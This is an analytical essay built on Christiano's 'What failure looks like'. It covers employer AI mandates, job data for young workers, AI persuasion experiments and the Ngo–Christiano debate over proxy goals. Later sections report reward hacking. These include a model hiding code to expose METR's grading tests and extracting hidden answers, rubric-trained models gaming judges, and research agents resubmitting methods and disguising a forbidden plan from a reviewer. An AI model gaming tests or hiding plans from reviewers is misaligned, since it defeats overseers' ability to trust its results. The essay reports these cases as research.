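Even in a country whose police and courts still rely on human judgment, a translator has to decide whether to use AI for a contract, and a voter whether to ask it about a candidate. The translator may lose clients to other translators if she refuses. The voter hardly competes with anyone, because his vote counts the same as that of a neighbor who consults the best AI adviser. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, voters, citizens and investors lose because someone persuades or misleads them. Christiano doesn't mention employees who refuse to use AI.

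### Employers who require AI

A worker who refuses to use AI can lose her job in two ways. Customers or employers may prefer someone else because she works more slowly or less well without it. This is the market penalty that the refusal claim predicts. Or her manager may require everyone to use AI, and then she can lose her job even if her work is as good as anyone's. Such a rule reflects what managers believe about AI, and they may be wrong.

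Some employers made such rules in 2025. In April, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that he expected all of them to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding tools and had fired those who missed the deadline without a good reason. He was checking whether they had signed up, not how well they worked. Wilkins, in *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, writes that other employers have fired people who wouldn't adopt AI, but he names none.

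Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. In early 2026 it began ranking staff by how many tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) they used, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were having AI agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon officially told managers to ignore these figures when evaluating people, Maruccia reports in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, but employees said managers looked anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Gergely's *The Pulse* describes similar behavior at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

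Token counts are a proxy of the kind Christiano describes. They were a reasonable sign that people were trying the tools until those people had a reason to inflate them. Suppose two engineers each fix ten bugs by hand, and one also leaves an agent summarizing old emails overnight. She ranks far above her colleague by token count, though she has done the same work and cost the company more. If their manager then marks the colleague down, the penalty comes entirely from the manager's rule.

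Amazon soon closed its leaderboard. It said the ranking had achieved its purpose, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October Amazon told its engineers to judge AI by its effects on customers and the business. Amazon still expected AI to be central to software development, so an engineer who refused it altogether would probably still be in trouble.

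Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. This one was easy because managers could see from the AI bills that something was wrong. The episode also shows that a worker can meet a usage target and keep her own judgment, by letting an agent sort her email and making the important decisions herself. Such rules therefore mostly punish people who openly refuse to use AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

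The best-known evidence about the job market comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026.

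Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, while it has grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

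The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with doing the task themselves. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down.

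Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some differences between exposed and other occupations appeared before ChatGPT. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026.

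Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment where they most expected one, in the summer of 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared that summer with earlier ones. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. They found some evidence that unemployment was linked to how easily an occupation's work can be done remotely, which gives some support to Deming's explanation.

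Both findings could be true. If a graduate can't get a programming job and becomes a sales representative instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. She may still have lost, for example, the higher pay or the training she would have had as a programmer.

Neither study shows what happens to workers who refuse to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assign exposure to whole occupations, so a young programmer who uses AI all day counts the same as one who never uses it. Fairlie and Wu also don't separate workers who use AI from those who refuse. If AI does cause the gap, it does so mainly because employers hired fewer people, which an applicant can't avoid by being keen on AI. Most of the loss would then come from employers' decisions to delegate rather than workers' decisions to refuse.

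To measure the penalty for refusing, researchers would have to follow people who do the same job at the same firm, some of whom use AI and some of whom don't. Even that comparison could mislead, because those who refuse may also be older, more skilled or already thinking of leaving. METR's randomized trials of programmers avoided this problem, but they didn't follow anyone's career.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

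Using AI may not protect a worker's job either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them improved the result where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made it worse where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so many tested systems much weaker than today's.

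A trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024 found a similar pattern in medicine. They asked 50 doctors to work through written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently made little use of its abilities. However, the written cases came with the relevant facts already selected, which doesn't happen with real patients.

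A worker with better judgment than the AI loses something by refusing to use it, but she is still worth employing. If her judgment is worse than the AI's, using it improves her work, but her employer might get even better results from the AI alone. In that case, her refusal matters much less than whether her employer wants a person in the job.

This has been a real possibility in at least one kind of work, persuasion by text message, since at least 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people talked by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared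 with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row covers the 43 who came back for two more four-hour sessions, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

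In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. A charity that pays to raise donations would have a financial reason to replace those canvassers with AI, even if no manager had made a rule about AI. But when Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Charities that depend on people giving every month might benefit less.

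AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's message length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. These experiments didn't test a person and AI working together, so they don't show how a canvasser who used AI to draft her messages would have done.

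### What persuasion does to accuracy

Christiano contrasts persuading someone, such as Bob in the voting example, with helping them figure out what's true. Several of the same researchers came close to testing that contrast in earlier experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

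One of their training methods is almost exactly the trial and error Christiano describes. They trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, another model produced at least a dozen possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A second method, training models to imitate successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

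Instructions made a bigger difference. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers combined everything that made AI more persuasive, they estimated that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average setup.

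As far as the researchers could tell, the models persuaded people by making many claims, not by lying. When they told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models did make more mistakes when they made more claims. Still, this is less sinister than the manipulation in Part I, and Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, so some participants probably came away better informed.

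But listeners didn't punish mistakes either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A campaign that selects its AI only for winning votes therefore has little reason to pay for fact-checking. This supports Christiano's contrast, although the loss of accuracy was moderate and was measured in ten-minute conversations, not over decades of optimization.

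### Why refusing an AI adviser doesn't protect a voter

Bob might respond by never asking AI about politics. That would protect him from a bad adviser, but a campaign could still use AI to message him. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their conversation partner was a person or AI, and they cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

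Bob could go further and ignore political messages from strangers. This would work fairly well against the AI in these experiments, because the largest effects came from long conversations that few people would have without being paid. The effects also faded over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that talked to voters in the last week before an election, or many times over a year, might lose less of its effect, but nobody has tested repeated conversations in this way.

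Ignoring the messages doesn't protect Bob from the election result. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 5,200 support Alice and the rest support her opponent. The opponent's AI talks to 4,000 of Alice's supporters and persuades 6 percent of them to switch. That moves 240 votes, and Alice loses by 5,040 to 4,960. Bob and the other supporters who ignored the messages still vote for Alice, but her opponent governs them too. Bob's judgment is as good as it was, but it has less effect on what happens.

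For the two campaigns, refusing to use AI is an ordinary competitive disadvantage. If only Alice's opponent uses it, Alice probably loses votes she would otherwise have kept, and if both use it, their efforts may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their systems will argue for. Having two campaigns that were equally good at using AI would not make the town's voters better off.

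An investor who refuses an AI adviser is in a similar position. Keeping a trusted human adviser avoids the manipulative advisers in Christiano's story, but the human still reads reports that companies may have written with AI to make themselves look good. Investors also compete a little more than voters do, because one who picks worse companies ends up with less money and so less influence over the others.

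Refusing may even leave Bob worse protected. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims, so he might benefit from an AI system that checks them. In the 2025 experiments, a language model that could search the web gave accuracy ratings close to those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But Bob would have to trust the checker's makers, and if they had selected it for user satisfaction, it might tell him what he wanted to hear. He could also ask friends who know the candidates. All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues think AI may not have the same advantage over people the listener already knows and trusts.

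## Whether AI can also serve goals that are hard to measure

In the argument so far, people have mostly had two options, AI that pursues a proxy or slower human judgment. A third would be AI that pursues what its user wants, including things nobody can measure. Someone with access to it could refuse AI that pursues a proxy and lose only the difference in performance between the two. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption depends on this third option, because copying a rival's methods only helps people whose AI works for them.

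How long delegators take to overtake refusers depends heavily on the gap between their growth rates. In the growth example, delegators growing at 8 percent a year overtook refusers growing at 3 percent after about 46 years. If the refusers used AI that served their real goals and grew at 7.5 percent instead, the delegators would need about 470 years.

### A weakness of particular methods

A reader of the 2019 essay asked why advanced AI should favor measurable goals, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue vague ones too. Christiano agreed that this wasn't "a general or necessary feature of AI" and said he was describing machine learning as people practice it. He added that overcoming this weakness would, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

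In Christiano's median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he thought they would probably solve enough of it to stop AI from doing anything as overt as killing people, at least for a long time. Part I therefore describes a narrow failure in a world where people have already solved much of the alignment problem.

Other commenters thought even this was too gloomy. One expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning. Another thought that anyone with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would undo things like news feeds that maximize clicks. A reply objected that this plan works best if the AI proposes solutions people can check, but if people could check them, supervising AI would have been fairly easy from the start.

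### Cheap feedback and good feedback

In 2021 Ngo argued that a police system that reasoned broadly enough to hide its failures should also be easier to train toward vague goals. People reason that broadly, and they can follow vague instructions and learn a new idea from a few examples. Christiano answered that understanding a goal is different from being motivated by it. For example, a salesman may know what would be best for his customer and still sell him something else.

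Ngo then distinguished two kinds of measurement. Type one is easy enough to collect in the enormous quantities that training requires. Type two is good enough to show whether a system already in use is doing its job, and people can put far more effort into each judgment because they need so few. For example, a police department's supplier might train a system on the number of complaints per shift. Once the system is running, the city can send criminologists to interview residents, compare hospital records and reopen old cases. Ngo expected thousands of people to spend years studying the most powerful systems in this way. The system might learn to discourage complaints, but he saw no reason for it to fool the criminologists, because nothing in its training had rewarded it for that.

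If Ngo is right, serving the real goal costs little more than paying the criminologists. A commenter guessed that a type-two judgment could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a type-one judgment. If a rating in training costs ten cents, each expert judgment could cost a city $100 to $1,000.

Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to converge. Developers keep the training methods whose systems do best on their strongest evaluation, because it is their best estimate of what they care about. They could also train a model to predict the experts' verdicts and use its predictions as cheap feedback, or collect perhaps 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He didn't think long periods would be much of an obstacle either. Training that already covers tasks lasting from a second to a month spans more than six powers of ten in duration, and going from a month to two years adds little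 more than one.

Ngo doubted that slow results could shape a system much. A one-year trial produces one result a year, so most improvement comes from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks. He thought that if a system trained on one-week results still looked good after a year, either its designers had found a sound method or it was deceiving them.

Christiano's main point was that both kinds of feedback differ only in degree, whereas nobody can even cleanly define what people really want. He imagined developers who train a system on people's verdicts after a week, check it against their verdicts after a year, and care about their verdicts after a hundred years. He considered this much easier than the real situation, but still saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check and fail later.

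Who is right probably depends on the goal. The criminologists' murder figures are close to the true number, because bodies are hard to hide. But if the city wants residents to feel free to criticize the police, the criminologists have to rely on what residents tell them, and a system that has made residents cautious will have affected those answers too.

### Following instructions or pleasing the evaluator

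Suppose developers train a system by giving it thousands of instructions and having people rate how well it carries them out. The system might come to aim at following instructions, or at doing whatever its evaluators would rate highly. The two aims nearly always lead to the same behavior in training.

Ngo thought that a system would more naturally learn to follow instructions than to seek high ratings. It receives the instructions directly, while the ratings only adjust it afterwards. It may not even have a concept of ratings when its aims take shape, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without giving them that concept. Early in training, the system would also be too bad at fooling people to gain much by trying.

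Christiano thought that aiming for high ratings was at least as natural and would earn a better score, because the two aims lead to different behavior only when a false impression gets a higher rating. He said that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them. He also saw no way to test which aim a system had learned, since either would produce behavior that looked good over long periods.

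Ngo and Christiano were both uncertain. Ngo at first thought Christiano meant that a system trained to reduce crime would learn to reduce reports of crime. He found it more plausible that the system would learn the broader lesson of pleasing its evaluator, but had no strong opinion on how likely that was. Christiano said he often argued to pessimists that the chance of a good outcome was at least 25 or 50 percent if people really tried, and to optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 percent.

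### Cheating on an outside test

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, bear on Ngo's expectation that AI won't game evaluations outside its training. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

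| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It built the tasks to evaluate models, so they are closer to Ngo's type two than to type one, and the model gamed them anyway. Ngo could fairly reply that software tasks with hidden automatic tests look much like the tasks companies train on, so the model may have carried over a habit of gaming tests from training. METR also caught the cheating, much as Ngo expected evaluators would.

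METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the report, though METR says the company's review didn't change the report's conclusions.

A buyer who looks only at the score would conclude that the model can do almost seven weeks of full-time work on its own, but paying somebody to read through the attempts lowers that estimate to about a day and a half. Software is among the easiest fields in which to define success, so checking that AI serves the real goal probably costs more in most other fields.

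### Written criteria for open-ended work

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. Researchers have tried to train AI on such tasks by using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to each question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this method. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer misses only the one with weight 3, its reward is 0.7. The survey cites work in which combining these rewards with rewards based on answers a program can check gave better results than using either alone. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies the method to open-ended writing.

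This directly challenges Christiano's division of goals. Someone who wants to help Bob think about the election could write criteria for good help, such as giving the best case for each candidate and separating facts from guesses. An AI system could then practice meeting those criteria in thousands of conversations.

So far, models trained on rubrics have learned to meet the criteria at the expense of the quality of their answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answers without it. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes in applying the criteria, yet some preference for the untrained model remained because the rubric left out ways in which an answer can be bad. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which starts from this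 result, reports that the gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present. A model can include everything in the rubric while its answers become less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded, like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who hurries because only punctuality pays.

Researchers have proposed fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric criteria at each training step, so the model trains against a changing list. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in the rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors.

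*Rubric Dropout* also comes close to putting Ngo's distinction into practice. Every 20 training steps, the model's answers to unfamiliar questions are graded by both the judge that supplies the training reward and a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge's scores pull ahead of the stronger judge's, the model is learning to score well with the training judge rather than to give better answers. This supports Christiano's expectation that developers would adjust training until their systems did well on the better measure. But the better measure is another language model, and the gap between its grades and what a thoughtful person would want remains unmeasured.

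Judging is cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run cost about $12 in judging fees and raised the average rubric score from 0.774 to 0.825, after which the score declined. The run used 402 questions with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 criteria in all. If an expert needs two minutes per criterion and charges $100 an hour, the criteria cost about $10,000, some 800 times as much as the judging. That is a small expense for a large developer, which can reuse the criteria for many models, but it would be a much larger one for a town that wanted a system suited to its own residents.

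Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no repair can close the gap completely. A trained model always falls short of its objective because it can represent only so much, its training data are a limited sample of the world, and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective also leaves out part of what the developer intended. They argue that strong enough optimization for the objective is likely to start working against that intention. Since nobody can tell in advance when this will happen, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

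They are right that some gap always remains, but it may be small or large. Employers accept a gap between what they want and what their staff do. Double grading also gives developers a rough warning, since they can stop when the judges begin to disagree, although disagreement only shows that the model has begun to fool the weaker judge. If Maier and colleagues are right, a careful developer gives up the performance it would have gained by continuing, while a careless rival continues and gains it. The amount lost depends on how early the careful developer has to stop.

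### Failures that benchmarks can measure

The most encouraging evidence comes from failures that researchers already know how to test for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of them, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and exploiting proxies. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results. Each trial took about half an hour of training. The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them.

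In all ten cases, the leading method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly every case they reduced the bad behavior in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. Gains from improving a single benchmark did not carry over. These results match Ngo's picture fairly well, since systems trained on easy-to-run tests improved on tests they hadn't seen. They don't refute Christiano, who also expected good performance on the best available tests and worried about goals that no test measures.

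The extra cost was low. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs at most $960, not counting the computing power for training. Chen and colleagues pay their human researchers $150 an hour, so an eight-hour day costs $1,200. They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans addressed. The comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

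In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A developer might therefore get most of the measured benefit with very little time and data.

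Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a method they reported. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, and in some it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. They caution that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

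### Work that people judge badly

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine the research that Chen and colleagues left out. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Writing well meets only the first part of this definition, because people recognize good writing fairly reliably. Developers can therefore train models on people's opinions, and models already write well. Deciding whether a body of research proves an AI system safe is much harder, because the experts may all be wrong in the same way.

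On such tasks, training an AI system on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to notice. More research doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-three chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 59,000. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and all would miss the flaw if it were false, that chance is at least one in ten.

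Bowkis and colleagues suggest two approaches. Developers can train AI on related tasks that people judge well and rely on the skill carrying over, as Ngo expected. For example, they might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it can then design a better one. But people would still have to judge the new test, which they do badly. Developers can also divide a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate and asking a person to settle a single disputed point. Some of those points will still need judgment, and nobody has a good method for recombining answers whose errors are linked.

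Most fields have an easier protection, because later experiments and practical failures expose mistakes. A company that trusts a bad AI-written business plan loses a year, but it eventually sees its sales fall and learns to judge better. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, since the failure that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on work that experts can judge but that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for computing power. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering.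 The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments and wrote up negative results. One reviewer called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents spent less than half their budget for model use. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made nearly all the same mistakes.

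The agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round, so poor feedback wasn't the main problem. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a training signal, which might lead to quick progress, but two bad papers can't show whether the reviewer recognizes a good one. They also found no serious attempt by the agents to deceive. This evidence fits Christiano's expectation that AI will be better at the measurable parts of a job, but it doesn't support the manipulation he describes.

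The experiment is limited because it covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers plan to repeat it with newer models. For the systems they tested, though, a research group would have lost little by keeping its own judgment. Suppose a project takes four months of engineering and four months of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents cut the engineering to one month, the group finishes in five months instead of eight. A rival that delegates everything finishes in a week with a paper that experts reject, and gains from it only if its funders judge research by the number of papers.

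The gap could widen as the work gets longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their five agents could test about 150 methods on a failure because each trial took only half an hour of training. If each trial had taken two days, they would have finished five. A company that waited for those results would release its system later than one that checked only for failures that show up in half an hour.
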